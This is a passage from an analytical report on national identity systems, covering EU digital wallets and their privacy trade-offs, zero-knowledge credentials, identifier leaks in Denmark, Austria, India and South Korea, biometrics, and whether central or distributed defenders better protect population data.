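The protection is weaker against a company that openly asks for too much data. A user in a hurry may dismiss a warning, and the wallet will show no warning if the company's registration is too broad. If a registrar lets a nightclub register for full names and addresses, every wallet will treat that request as legitimate. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether registrars question what applicants say they need.

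### An over-18 check

Marta orders wine online, and the shop asks her wallet whether she is over 18. Her phone shows her the request and, once she agrees, sends the answer from a single-use copy of her credential. The shop checks that the issuer is on a trusted list, that the signature and hash are correct, that nobody has revoked the copy, and that the phone holds the right key.

| Party | What it learns from the check | What more it could learn |
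|---|---|---|
| Shop | The buyer is over 18, and which issuer signed | Her name and address, from the order |
| Issuer | Nothing | That Marta used this shop, if it kept the copy's unique values and the shop passes them on |
| Wallet provider, keys on phones | Nothing | What the app can see, if the provider changes the app to report it |
| Wallet provider, keys on servers | That Marta's wallet signed something, and when | Possibly which shop, depending on the design |
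| Host of the revocation list | That somebody downloaded the list | Roughly whose credential it was, if the list is short |

The shop gets Marta's name and address because it has to deliver the wine, but it does not get her date of birth, document number or photo. Selective disclosure keeps a customer anonymous only if nothing else in the transaction identifies her, as when she pays cash over the counter.

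### What stays central

The EU design has several central points besides the issuers' signing keys, as Konstantinidis and colleagues' "decentralisation paradox" predicts. Biometric Update describes national trusted lists of qualified trust service providers, and other machine-readable lists of wallet providers, relying parties and attribute authorities. If a wallet provider keeps users' keys on its own servers, those servers are also central points.

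The issuing service also needs access to everyone in the population register. If it rereads a person's record each time it renews their credentials, 10 million wallets renewed weekly would require about 1.4 million lookups a day, the same rate as the intruder's in Denmark. A simple volume alarm could not distinguish a theft at that rate from normal traffic. The register would need a finer check, such as whether each lookup matches a request from that person's wallet.

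### What one break-in would expose

The table compares break-ins at different points in a country with 10 million wallet users.

| What the intruder controls | Data exposed | Whom the intruder could impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| One phone, unlocked | All of one person's credentials | That person, until the issuer revokes the credentials |
| A shop that asks only for age | "Over 18" for each customer, plus any order details | Nobody |
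| A bank that needs full identity | The identity data it kept on its customers | Nobody through the wallet |
| A wallet provider's updates | Whatever the app can read, for everyone who installs the bad update | Possibly the same people |
| A wallet provider's server of keys | Little or nothing directly | Up to 10 million people |
| An issuer's signing key | Nothing directly | Anyone, including people who have no wallet |

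In the first row, if each phone has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the country loses an average of 200,000 people's credentials annually. As with the ten registers, splitting the credentials across phones leaves the average loss unchanged but, if the phones fail independently, replaces a rare total loss with frequent small ones. These losses come on top of the population register's own risk.

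Many phones could fail at once if the wallet app has a flaw, or if they share a faulty chip, as Estonia's ID cards did in 2017. Romania has adopted Germany's open-source wallet, so a flaw that German developers miss could affect both populations, but a review in either country also protects both.

The EU's age-verification app raises the same issue. The Age Verification Blueprint's *Latest Releases* (2026) offers sample apps that states and companies can use to build their own, and warns that the samples need "security hardening" before real use. The warning accompanied the release of 7 November 2026, weeks before the wallet deadline. Such warnings are normal for sample code, but a country in a hurry might harden it too little, and anyone can use AI to search the published code for the remaining vulnerabilities.

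The case in the bottom row of the table is the worst for impersonation, because relying parties throughout the EU would accept the forged credentials. The only quick remedy is to stop trusting the issuer's key, which also invalidates every genuine credential signed with that key.

An issuer could spread its users over 20 keys, so that withdrawing one would interrupt service for 500,000 people instead of 10 million. This would not limit forgery, because a thief with any of the keys could still forge a credential for anyone, unless relying parties knew which key the issuer used for each person. It would also reduce privacy somewhat, because the key that signed a credential would reveal which group of 500,000 its holder belonged to.

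The regulation could also interrupt service, because a country must suspend its wallets without undue delay if a security breach makes them unreliable. It must withdraw them if it hasn't fixed the problem within three months. Older cards and other logins would help people keep using services during a suspension, as Mobile-ID did for some Estonians in 2017.

### Signatures that allow linking

Article 5a(16) of the regulation requires that the technical framework not let issuers obtain data they could use to track or link what people do with their credentials. The framework must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability, which means that two uses of a credential cannot be traced to the same person.

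Flamini and colleagues argue that the signatures in the current design cannot deliver this. A conventional signature is a unique value, which helps security but harms privacy. Single-use copies prevent relying parties from linking visits among themselves, but they don't help if the issuer cooperates with a relying party, because the issuer made all the copies and knows which ones it gave to Marta.

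AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)* considers this case. An issuer of over-18 credentials could store the salts, hashes, keys and signatures of every credential it issues. If it later obtained the same values from a relying party, it could work out who had used that party's service. Slides from HPI, a German research institute, also conclude that a malicious issuer can link people's activity even when it issues credentials in batches.

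An honest issuer can delete the values after issuing the credentials, and then nobody can make the match. But Marta cannot check that it did, and a law or a new government could order it to stop deleting. The disagreement is largely about whether a promise to delete is enough. The regulation says the framework shall "not allow" issuers to obtain such data, which suggests that a promise is not enough.

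Thieves can also exploit stored values. A shop's list of anonymous over-18 checks is almost worthless by itself, but a thief who also steals the issuer's log of unique values can match the two and learn who visited the shop. This may be harmless for a wine merchant's customers, but pornography and gambling sites will use the same check.

Flamini and colleagues give two reasons why the EU has not adopted signatures that avoid the problem. First, the framework's designers concentrated on the wallet's version of the identity card, which must meet the highest level of assurance and may use only cryptographic methods from an approved list. These signatures are not on the list, and the secure hardware in phones does not support them. Second, most uses of a full identity credential need little anonymity. A bank opening an account, for example, has to know who the customer is.

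These reasons are sound for bank accounts but weak for age checks. Flamini and colleagues themselves would start with age checks, which need more privacy and less security. AEPD's *Response to ARF Discussion topics* goes further, recommending that the better methods be considered as the default for all transactions. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups have warned that the safeguards are not ready and that wallets could make Europeans easier to track.

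### Zero-knowledge alternatives

The better methods use zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces the relying party that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Marta's phone would prove that it holds a valid credential from a trusted issuer showing that she is over 18, without revealing the signature, the hashes or the public key. Each proof is different, so the relying party and the issuer would have no common value to compare, even if they pooled all their data. She could also use one credential as often as she liked, so issuers would no longer need to sign billions of copies.

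Researchers have had practical schemes of this kind for 25 years, but most need a special type of signature, of which BBS is the best known. Phones and governments mostly use another type, ECDSA, which was not designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Adopting BBS would require issuers to change their systems, and Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, identify this as one reason anonymous credentials have been hard to deploy.

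Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, found a way to keep the existing signatures, so the issuer need not change anything. They write out the whole procedure for checking an ECDSA credential as a circuit, a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The phone then proves that it has carried out those steps correctly on a real credential, without revealing the credential.

Speed used to be the main objection. The comparison *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) reports that Frigo and shelat's scheme took 1.17 seconds to make a proof and 0.68 seconds to check it on a Pixel 6, a phone from 2021. A competing scheme needed 140 seconds of one-time preparation for each mobile driving licence, even on a workstation.

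More recent estimates are lower. The table gives those of Flamini and colleagues, who describe them as rough guesses.

| Issuer's signature | Signature in the phone's hardware | Time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A type suited to zero-knowledge proofs | about 10 ms | 1 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA, with a specialised proof | about 350 ms | 125 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA, with a simple circuit | about 350 ms | 1.5 kB |
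| ECDSA | ECDSA, with a complex circuit (Frigo and shelat's approach) | about 400 ms | 300 kB |

None of these times would bother a customer much. Size could matter more in a physical shop than online, where even 300 kB is smaller than many photos. Over NFC, the short-range radio in payment terminals, 300 kB would take about six seconds at a common speed of 424 kilobits a second, and 1.5 kB would take a small fraction of a second.

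Google already uses Frigo and shelat's scheme outside the EU's framework, for age verification in Google Wallet, according to a blog post by Mohnblatt. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary phones, but it does not show that an EU certifier would approve it for national identity. The standards body ETSI is working on a dedicated standard for the EU wallet, and the internet standards body IETF is working on the underlying methods, including BBS.

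Stronger privacy makes credential sharing harder to detect. If nobody can link two uses of a credential, nobody can notice that a thousand teenagers are using the same adult's proof of age. The usual defence is to tie the credential to a key in one phone's secure hardware, so that each proof needs that phone. Flamini and colleagues consider the technical side of this solved, even for phones that support only ECDSA. The defence is still partial, because an adult can lend an unlocked phone to a younger brother.

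The issuer's identity can also reveal information about the holder. If Marta's over-18 credential comes from Malta, the shop knows that she is one of about half a million people. With BBS credentials, her phone could prove that one of a set of trusted issuers signed the credential without revealing which one. Flamini and colleagues report that such a proof is under 5 kB for 64 issuers, which is more than enough issuers for the 27 member states.

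Quantum computers are another reason for caution, though here they threaten security more than privacy. According to Flamini and colleagues, a future quantum computer could forge new proofs but could not use recorded ones to find out who made them. The ECDSA signatures in the current design have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to keep that design.

Flamini and colleagues recommend some of their own methods, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their claim that the cryptography is ready is still easy to believe, because Google has deployed a slower version. They concede that standardisation is missing, and that could take years for a system that 27 countries must certify. In the meantime, issuers will be signing credentials whose unique values they could keep.

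### The 170 million ID scans

The strongest argument for selective disclosure is what businesses do without it. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, reported on 3 September that someone was selling more than 170 million scans of identity documents. The scans are allegedly linked to IDScan.net, a US company that provides document-scanning software to businesses. They probably cover fewer people than the number of scans suggests, because regular customers of a bar or a dispensary may show their licences many times.

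A scan of a driving licence typically shows about ten pieces of data, including name, address, date of birth, licence number, photo and signature. If the figure of 170 million scans is right, they contain about 1.7 billion pieces of data. A business that only needed to know whether its customers were old enough could have stored a single "yes" for each customer, or nothing.

Selective disclosure would also have made the scans much less useful for impersonation. A thief can submit a picture of someone's licence to any website that accepts pictures, but cannot reuse a stolen wallet presentation, because the next relying party will send a different random number and the thief's phone lacks the key to sign it.

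It would not have helped every business. A car rental company has to know who is driving its car, and the law requires a bank to keep records of its customers' identities. Both would still receive names and addresses from a wallet, which a thief could then steal. McConvey presents the breach as strengthening the case for privacy-preserving credentials, which is right for age checks but only partly right for businesses that must identify their customers.

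Suppose 20 businesses each keep a scan of Marta's identity card, and each has a 2% chance of a leak in a year. The chance that at least one scan leaks is 33%. If 15 of the businesses need only her age and keep no scan, the chance falls to about 10%. Improving the population register could not reduce this risk, because the scans are stored outside it.

### Whether wallets leave "no database to hack"

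A wallet system doesn't need a new central store of everybody's credentials, and a thief has to get into people's phones to steal the credentials held there. The system still leaves databases to hack, although supporters of wallets sometimes claim otherwise. The population register still exists, as do the registers of drivers, students and patients. Issuers may keep logs of what they issued, some providers will hold millions of keys, and banks will go on keeping customer files.

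Wallets could still make the register safer indirectly, by reducing the number of organisations that need to query it. A Danish company that got a new customer's address from the customer's wallet wouldn't need a CPR account for that purpose, which could leave attackers with one fewer account to hijack.

How many accounts a country could close depends on why companies have them. A wallet supplies an address only when a customer presents it, so it does not tell an insurer that a customer moved house last month. The company at the centre of the Danish theft reportedly sold such updates. Insurers could ask customers to confirm their address through the wallet once a year, but some customers would forget, so many companies would probably want to keep their accounts.

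## Numbers and biometrics that cannot be replaced

A company that keeps files on its Danish customers can use the CPR number to tell one Jens Hansen from another. Every resident has one, no two people share one, and people normally keep theirs for life. Problems arise when a receptionist accepts the number as proof that a caller is Jens Hansen, because that works only if very few others know it, and the number is more useful as an identifier when many organisations do.

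### A name that people used as a password

Danes have often identified themselves by CPR number when phoning a doctor or collecting prescription medicine, according to B.T.'s *Styrelse* (2026). On 6 October, the day after the theft of 8.8 million people's data became public, Laila Reenberg, head of Denmark's civil security agency, told reporters that people can no longer assume that someone who gives a CPR number is the person it belongs to.

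The practice was already weak, since more than a thousand companies, according to B.T., had access to the register. If 20 organisations hold someone's number and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one leaks it over 80 years is 80%. If the person got a new number every year, the chance that the current one had leaked would never rise above 2%.

The agency now advises organisations not to release sensitive information to someone who gives only a CPR number, name and address, according to B.T.'s *Styrelse opfordrer til øget kontrol efter CPR-sag* (2026). Organisations can ask for a MitID login, send a one-time code to a phone number or email address already on file, or ask for a detail specific to the relationship, such as a contract number. For certain financial or security changes, the agency recommends that people come in person with identification. The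 code is useful only if the phone number was already on file, because an impostor would supply a new one.

On 26 November, Christina Egelund, Denmark's digitalisation minister, told Danes to get used to the CPR number not being private. Frølich quotes her as saying that they must instead use MitID, among other things, to prove who they are. Yet *Personoplysninger*, a guide from Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, classes the number as confidential.

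Both positions make sense, because a leaked number can do harm by letting a thief combine stolen files, even when nobody accepts it as a password. A clinic should therefore assume that strangers know a patient's number, and still keep it off any list where it isn't needed. Organisations may wrongly take Egelund's wording as permission to spread the number more freely.

In October Egelund said it was too early to tell whether anyone would need a new CPR number, according to B.T. Replacing a number would mean changing it in every payroll, patient file and register that holds it, and there is much less reason to do this if organisations stop accepting the number as proof of identity. The ministry expects to finish its review of the CPR system before Christmas, Jyllands-Posten reports.

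### How one number joins two datasets

Imagine that a thief has two stolen lists. The people and numbers in them are invented. The first comes from a pharmacy:

| Number | Born | Postcode | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | 12 March 1961 | 5000 | Sleeping pills |
| 8203 | 3 July 1988 | 8000 | Pregnancy test |

The other comes from a trade union:

| Number | Name | Born | Postcode | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
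| 8203 | Sofie Holm | 3 July 1988 | 8000 | City library |
| 9650 | Ali Demir | 20 May 1975 | 2100 | Bus company |

A thief has a pharmacy's list, which contains no names, and a union's list, which contains nothing about health. Both lists include national identity numbers. By matching the number 8203, the thief learns that Sofie Holm, who works at the city library, bought a pregnancy test. Ordinary software can match millions of rows this way in minutes, and each further list with the same number adds more about her.

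### Austria's sector-specific identifiers

Under *The Austrian E-Government Act* (Austrian Federal Law Gazette, 2004), a person has a different identifier in each area of government, and each area's databases must use that area's own identifier.

*bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) explains the calculation. A central authority first encrypts the person's number in the national residents' register with a secret key. It then combines the result with a public code for one area, such as tax, and hashes the combination. The person always gets the same tax identifier, but nobody can work out the original number or the health identifier from it. Like the salts in the EU wallet, the secret key stops anyone from finding the original number by guessing.

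If a tax office, for example, needs to ask a health agency about a person, the central authority gives the tax office the person's health identifier, encrypted so that only the health agency can decrypt it. The Act requires the authority to mix in changing data that the tax office does not know. Otherwise the encrypted identifier would be a fixed number that the tax office could store and match.

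Companies can also have their own identifiers for customers. The company's number replaces the sector code, according to JUSLINE's *§ 14 E-GovG Erzeugung von bPK für die Verwendung des E-ID*. Under this rule, the pharmacy and the union would have had unrelated identifiers for Sofie Holm.

A thief could still match the two lists by date of birth and postcode. In a country of 6 million, about 200 living people share each full date of birth. Even if one person in a thousand shared Sofie's full name, there would be about an 80% chance that no one else with that name was born on the same date, and most full names are rarer than that. Sector-specific identifiers therefore protect people best in files that hold neither names nor birth dates, such as usage logs and research data.

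Austria's systems often keep people's identifiers together with their names and dates of birth. The login page of oesterreich.gv.at, the government portal, lists the data it passes on: the user's name, date of birth and identifier for the portal's area of government, plus a dozen encrypted identifiers for other areas. Someone who stole the portal's user records could match them with a stolen tax file by name and date of birth, without using any of the identifiers.

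The design also makes the authority a new central point. It answers more than 2.5 billion queries a year, or about 270 per resident, and learns who logs in where and how often. If it stops working, public bodies cannot obtain identifiers. Its secret key is even more sensitive, although it contains no personal data. A thief who copied the key could calculate everyone's identifier in every area and easily join all previously stolen files.

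Krenn and colleagues propose letting people's own devices calculate the identifiers. An older Austrian citizen card could do this too, but the organisation receiving an identifier could not tell whether it was genuine or a random string. In the new design, the device also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the identifier is genuine. Making an identifier and its proof took under 5 milliseconds on mid-range hardware from 2022. The authority would no longer see each login, but it would keep the ability to link identifiers across areas, which Austrian law requires. The proposal would therefore reduce surveillance and the effect of outages much more than the damage done if the authority were compromised.

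### Virtual IDs, tokens and vaults in India

India has kept its lifelong Aadhaar number but has tried to stop organisations from collecting it. In January 2018, the month of the Tribune report, UIDAI's *Enhancing Privacy of Aadhaar holders* (2018) announced two substitutes for the number.

The first, a virtual ID, is a random 16-digit number that a person can give instead of their Aadhaar number. Only the holder can create one, and only one works at a time. The holder can replace it after a minimum period, and any copy of the old virtual ID that an organisation has kept then stops working. Using one is optional, however, and it does not protect Aadhaar numbers that people have already given out.

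Because virtual IDs change, an organisation needs a stable identifier to recognise returning customers. UIDAI gives it a 72-character token for each person, which stays the same for that organisation but differs for every other. Two organisations therefore cannot use tokens to merge their databases, and nobody else can authenticate with a stolen one.

Organisations that the law requires to use the Aadhaar number, which UIDAI calls "global" agencies, may still store it. A thief who breaks into two of them can match their customers by that number, as before. The change was also slow. UIDAI had told everyone to switch by June 2018, but various banks still needed more time a year later, according to UIDAI's *Implementation of Virtual ID and UID Token and Limited e-KYC* (2019).

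Where an organisation keeps Aadhaar numbers in an encrypted data vault, its other systems use a substitute called a reference key, which only the vault can convert back into the number. UIDAI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Aadhaar Data vault (ADV)* (2025) now refers organisations to a specification for encryption methods and key strength, which the national auditors had found missing.

The document also bars organisations from using a hash of the Aadhaar number as the reference key. An Aadhaar number has 12 digits, and the last is a check digit, so there are at most 100 billion possibilities. A computer that tried a billion a second could hash them all in under two minutes. UIDAI allows bank account numbers and income tax numbers as reference keys if nobody can work out the Aadhaar number from them. If two organisations both chose the tax number, they would again have a common identifier.

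An organisation may keep names, birth dates and addresses outside the vault if it does not store them with the Aadhaar number or the token. This keeps everyday systems usable, but a thief can still steal from them the same kinds of details that identified Sofie Holm.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-specific identifier | Matching a tax file to a health file by number | Match names and birth dates, or steal the central key |
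| Virtual ID | Using the number after the holder has replaced it | Use Aadhaar numbers collected earlier |
| Token for each organisation | Matching two customer lists by token | Match names, or Aadhaar numbers where the law allows them |
| Data vault | Reading Aadhaar numbers in a stolen business database | Query the vault through a hijacked program that has access |

### South Korea's right to a new number

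South Korean companies once collected the 13-digit resident registration number so widely that a single hack of an internet company in 2011 exposed the numbers of about 70% of citizens. The law has since restricted use of the number, but leaks continue. *Over 5 mil. resident registration number records leaked in Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports more than 5.05 million exposures in 130 cases that regulators decided between 2021 and September 2026.

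*주민등록번호 유출, 최근 6년간 505만건 넘었다* (김, 2026) reports that more than 5.05 million resident registration numbers leaked in six years, a count of records in which one person may appear several times. At least 720,000 of the leaked numbers were encrypted. The National Center for the Rights of the Child, a public body, leaked the most, with 1.16 million numbers in three incidents. Losing children's numbers is especially damaging because thieves can use them for longest.

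South Korean law used to prevent people whose resident registration numbers had leaked from getting new ones. In December 2015 the Constitutional Court called this "an excessive violation of rights", according to *Court allows changes to national IDs*. *주민등록법 제7조 헌법불합치결정과 개정 법률에 관한 연구*, a study of the ruling, explains that the court accepted the purpose of the numbers and objected only to the blanket ban on changing them. In May 2016 parliament passed an amendment that lets a commission approve changes.

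Few people apply to change their number. The commission received 1,133 applications in the first nine months of 2026, and the monthly average was 32% lower than the year before, according to the Yonhap news report *개인정보 유출 잇따르는데…주민번호 변경신청은 32% 줄어* (차, 2026). The commission attributes the drop to a decline in telephone fraud. It does not accept a vague fear of harm as a reason for a change, so someone whose number has leaked may have to keep it if they have no specific evidence of danger.

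This strictness limits the work of updating records, because every organisation that holds the old number has to record the new one. At present, anyone whose number changes has to visit each of their banks and insurers. The government plans to let them update their records at all their financial companies in one visit from 2027, according to 이데일리's *이름·주민번호 바꿨다면…금융사 1곳만 방문해도 개인정보 일괄 변경* (2026).

South Korea has also changed the format of its resident registration numbers. The old digits encoded date of birth, sex and place of registration, followed by a sequence digit and a check digit. Anyone who knew the first three facts had only ten numbers to try. Since October 2020, the last six digits of new numbers have been random, which raises the possibilities to a million. This makes guessing much harder but does not help people whose number has already leaked. A replacement number also starts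 with the same birth date, so a thief can still use that date to link the person's old and new records.

### The online number that took its place

Korean websites now recognise people by a code called "connecting information", or CI, which is calculated from the resident registration number. Like an Austrian identifier, it hides the original number. But a person has the same CI on every site, so it can be used to join datasets just as well as the number could. Another Korean code, DI, is different for each site and only checks whether somebody has registered there twice, so a thief gains much less from a leaked DI. To prevent matching, a one-way calculation must also produce a different code for each organisation.

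CI has already leaked on a large scale, including more than 836,000 codes from Lotte Card. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition MP Kim Sun-min complained that victims could not change a leaked CI. *"유출된 CI 갱신 요구권 보장해야"…처리 정지 요구엔 강제 탈퇴* (서, 2026) reports that victims asked six companies to stop using their CI. Most of the companies refused or told them to close their accounts, and one platform ended the customer's membership.

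The authentication industry wants CI codes to expire and be replaced at regular intervals, but the regulator had not settled on a plan by September (남궁, 2026, *온라인 주민번호 'CI' 제도개선 제자리걸음…업계는 '유효기간제' 도입 촉구*). Expiry would limit how long a stolen CI could be matched with newly stolen data, but two lists stolen in the same validity period would still match.

A smaller reform will come sooner. 이데일리's *주민번호·CI 분리보관 앞당긴다…잇단 해킹에 내년 1월 조기 시행* (2026) reports that from January 2027, four months earlier than planned, organisations must store CI and resident registration numbers separately. Separation will help less if an intruder who reaches one store can use the same administrator account to open the other.

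### Fingerprints as names and as proof

Officials can also use a fingerprint both to find out who someone is, by searching a database, and to confirm who they claim to be, by comparing it with a single record. A print is no more secret than a CPR number, since people leave copies on surfaces they touch. It works as proof only if the reader can distinguish a live finger from a copy and nobody can bypass the reader by feeding a stored print into the system.

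A state can give someone a new number after a leak, but a person whose fingerprint leaks can only switch to another finger, and has only nine others. Fingerprints also undermine sector-specific identifiers, because if a tax database and a health database both held prints, a thief who stole both could match the people in them without a common number.

Courts may treat the two kinds of data differently. In May 2015, South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld a rule requiring identity card applicants to provide all ten fingerprints, in its *Case on Putting Ten Fingerprints on Application* (2015). Seven months later, it ruled on resident registration numbers. South Koreans can therefore apply to replace their number, but they must still provide their fingerprints, which they can never replace.

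### On the card or in a central database

A government that collects fingerprints can store them centrally or only on the chip of each person's card. In the second design, the issuing office deletes its copy once the card is ready. To check a cardholder, an official compares the finger with the print on the chip.

| | Only on the card's chip | In a central database |
|---|---|---|
| Whose prints one break-in exposes | The cardholder's | Potentially everyone's |
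| Confirming that a card belongs to its holder | Possible | Possible, even without the card |
| Finding someone enrolled under two names | Not possible by fingerprint | Usually possible |
| Replacing a lost card | Needs other proof of identity | A fingerprint can be enough |
| Finding the owner of an unknown print | Not possible | Possible, if the law allows it |

The best argument for storing biometrics centrally is that it lets a country search for duplicate enrolments, as India does. How much a country needs this search depends largely on its other records. Estonia's population register lists people from birth, so an adult who wants a second identity has to explain why there is no earlier record. India had no such complete list of adults when it started. A country with reliable records gains much less from fingerprints, though they can still catch frauds that a birth register misses, such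 as someone taking over the identity of a person who emigrated.

Permanent numbers and biometrics also carry risk for longer than other data. If a central database has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, someone who enrols at 15 and lives to 75 has about a 70% chance of being enrolled during at least one. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance is about 6%. A fingerprint stolen in the first decade will still be current in the last, when an address stolen at the same time will probably be out of date.

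A government could reduce the damage by storing fingerprints separately from names. A search would then show only whether an applicant had enrolled before. But searches of a whole population also produce false matches, and without names, staff would struggle to tell innocent applicants from fraudsters.

### What template protection can do

Biometric systems usually compare templates, which are sets of measurements such as the positions where fingerprint ridges end or divide. A template is sensitive because it contains the features that a matching system looks for.

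Websites protect passwords by storing only their hashes, but this does not work for fingerprints, because no two scans of a finger are identical and the slightest difference changes the whole hash. Template protection uses methods that tolerate small differences. One method scrambles the measurements according to a secret pattern and compares only the scrambled templates. If a thief copies the database but not the pattern, the operator can choose a new pattern, scramble everyone's prints again and reject the old templates. A bank and a ministry can also use different patterns so that a thief can't match their records.

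This replaces the stored template but not the finger. Someone who lifts a print from a glass, or who kept one from an old Indian fingerprint reader, can still try to make a fake finger, and the system will scramble the fake's measurements in the same way as the real ones. The protection also fails if a thief gets the pattern along with the templates. Scrambling can also discard useful detail, which may lead the system to reject more genuine users.

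The method works better for checking a person against one record, such as the one on a card, than for searching all records for duplicates. When checking one record, the system can scramble each person's print with a different pattern. To search for duplicates among prints scrambled with different patterns, the computer would have to scramble each new applicant's print with everyone else's pattern, and an intruder who took over that computer would have all the patterns. Using one pattern for everyone makes the search simpler, but theft of that pattern removes the protection for the whole population.

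A matching system can also compare templates without decrypting them, while a separate body holds the key. An intruder would then have to compromise both organisations to read the prints. Encrypted matching is much slower than ordinary matching, which is a serious obstacle in a country where each new applicant requires more than a billion comparisons.

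## Whether one strong defender beats many weaker ones

Separate registers, sector-specific identifiers and wallets all give a government more databases, keys and logins to defend. Supporters of central systems would rather assign the best security staff to one system. They argue that skilled staff are scarce, that one operator can watch and patch a system faster than hundreds can, and that a single system spreads the cost of AI-assisted code review over more people.

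### The case for one team

A shortage of security specialists matters most at night. India's cybersecurity agency found that AI tools let intruders finish an attack within hours, so somebody has to be on watch all the time. Keeping one person on watch takes about five staff, since a week has 168 hours. Suppose 30 agencies employ 200 specialists between them. If each agency keeps one person on watch, that takes 150 specialists and leaves 50 for repairs. A joint team could keep ten people on watch with 50 staff and have 150 left for repairs.

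The US Social Security Administration, which pays the country's state pensions, is an example of a strong central defender. Its commissioner, Bisignano (2025), told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency has more than 300 security professionals and a centre that watches its networks around the clock. Few small agencies could afford either. But a team shared between agencies loses some local knowledge, such as which old benefits software stops working after an update.

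A single operator also has to install each fix only once, whereas every member of X-Road has to install it separately. If each of 200 organisations has a 90% chance of installing a fix within a week, about 20 will still have the flaw by then, and the chance that all 200 have finished is practically zero.

The argument about review costs is weaker. Suppose a thorough review costs $1 million a year in a country of 10 million people. Reviewing one central system would cost ten cents a person, while reviewing 200 registers with 200 different programs would cost $20. But if the 200 registers all ran the same program, one review would cover them for ten cents a person. Review costs are therefore a reason to share software, which brings a risk of shared failure, but not a reason to merge data.

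### Staffing and old systems in Britain

The UK National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that more than half of the cybersecurity posts in several departments were vacant in 2023–24, which supports the claim that skill is scarce. Across government, one post in three was vacant or filled only temporarily, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. MPs also blamed civil service recruitment for being too slow to fill the gaps, according to UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall’s cyber resilience*, and merging the teams would not speed it up.

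Departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. About 28% of them (64) were rated red, meaning that serious problems were both likely and damaging. Civil Service World's *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns* adds that departments had no fully funded plans to repair half of the vulnerable systems, so a lack of money, as well as staff, delayed those repairs.

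The government had also begun checking its most important systems through a scheme called GovAssure, which covered 72 systems in 35 departments in its first year, according to the National Audit Office. In 2024, independent assessors found significant gaps in 58 critical systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* lists asset management (knowing what equipment and software an organisation has), monitoring and response planning among the weak points.

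These figures don't settle whether one defender would do better. They cover only central government, so they don't allow a comparison with local councils, which are smaller and may be worse off. The 58 systems were included because they were critical, so they are not a random sample. Vacancies and old systems are only indirect evidence of patching speed. A direct measure would be the number of days between a fix's release and its installation. All the figures predate the surge in AI-found flaws.

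### What one failure can reach

A central system attracts attackers who will spend almost anything to get in. Suppose it has 100 serious flaws and its defenders find and repair 95. An intelligence service that wants data on a whole population can keep searching until it finds one of the other five. Even if a bigger review cut the five to two, the service could still find one of those. After a certain point, a central operator gains more from limiting what an intruder can take than from looking for the last few flaws.

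Mistakes also reach further under a central defender. Most US federal bodies pay through systems run by one Treasury bureau, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that one employee on Treasury's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team had access to three of those systems in early 2025. President Trump had set up DOGE to modernise federal technology and cut waste.

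Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* reports that a DOGE employee could view, copy and print Treasury payment data, and was temporarily given the power to change and delete it in one system by mistake. Auditors found no evidence that the employee changed anything, but the employee did send payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encryption or approval. The same access mistake at a small agency with its own payment system would have put only that agency's payments at risk.

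The Treasury case also weakens the claim that central operators fix problems faster. The auditors made six recommendations in April 2026, and by late September the bureau had carried out none, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). The bureau had agreed with only three, so disagreement about what needed fixing may explain part of the delay.

The two designs are more evenly matched on outages. A shared login that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If 20 agencies run their own logins with the same reliability, each login is also down for about nine hours, so the average loss of service is the same. A shared outage is worse for someone who needs a pension payment and a tax document on the same afternoon, and it sends everyone to the telephone helplines at once. But a central operator can more easily afford a second data centre, and India's has one.

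### How cheap attacks change the comparison

Until recently, small operators could patch slowly because few attackers bothered with them. The example below uses invented figures to show what happens when that changes. A flaw in widely used software becomes public together with its fix, and attackers start using it five days later. A central operator has a 95% chance of installing the fix by then, while each of 200 small operators, which hold equal shares of the data, has a 60% chance. Attackers always try the central store, but they try only one in 20 of the small ones when attacks are expensive and all of them when attacks are cheap. The example assumes that every attack on an unpatched system succeeds.

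| Arrangement | Chance of being unpatched | Share of unpatched systems attacked | Average share of data lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store, expensive attacks | 5% | all | 5% | 5% |
| 200 small stores, expensive attacks | 40% | 1 in 20 | 2% | practically zero |
| Central store, cheap attacks | 5% | all | 5% | 5% |
| 200 small stores, cheap attacks | 40% | all | 40% | practically zero |
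| 200 small stores patched by one team, cheap attacks | 5% | all | 5% | between practically zero and 5% |

Cheap attacks do not change the central store's average loss, but they multiply the small stores' average loss by 20. The small stores' loss rises from less than half the central store's to eight times as much.

The gap matters more when emergencies are frequent, as they are now that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. With ten such flaws in a year, the central store has a 40% chance of losing everything. Each small store has only a 0.6% chance of surviving all ten, so nearly all the data is stolen by the end of the year, although in 200 separate thefts. This is the best argument for a central defender. It also complicates Willemson's advice to secure each dataset better, because that means securing 200 of them.

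But the central store does better only because its operator patches faster. If the small operators were equally quick, they would lose the same 5% on average, with almost no risk of losing everything at once. A central operator may even be slower, because an update that could cut off the whole country needs more testing. The argument therefore supports central patching much more than central storage. The last row of the table shows central patching with separate stores, where the risk of total loss is practically zero if delays affect one system at a time, but 5% if the whole patching team is late.

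Fast patching also doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A central store then loses everything the flaw can reach, while separate stores lose data only where they run the flawed software.

### The argument over Login.gov

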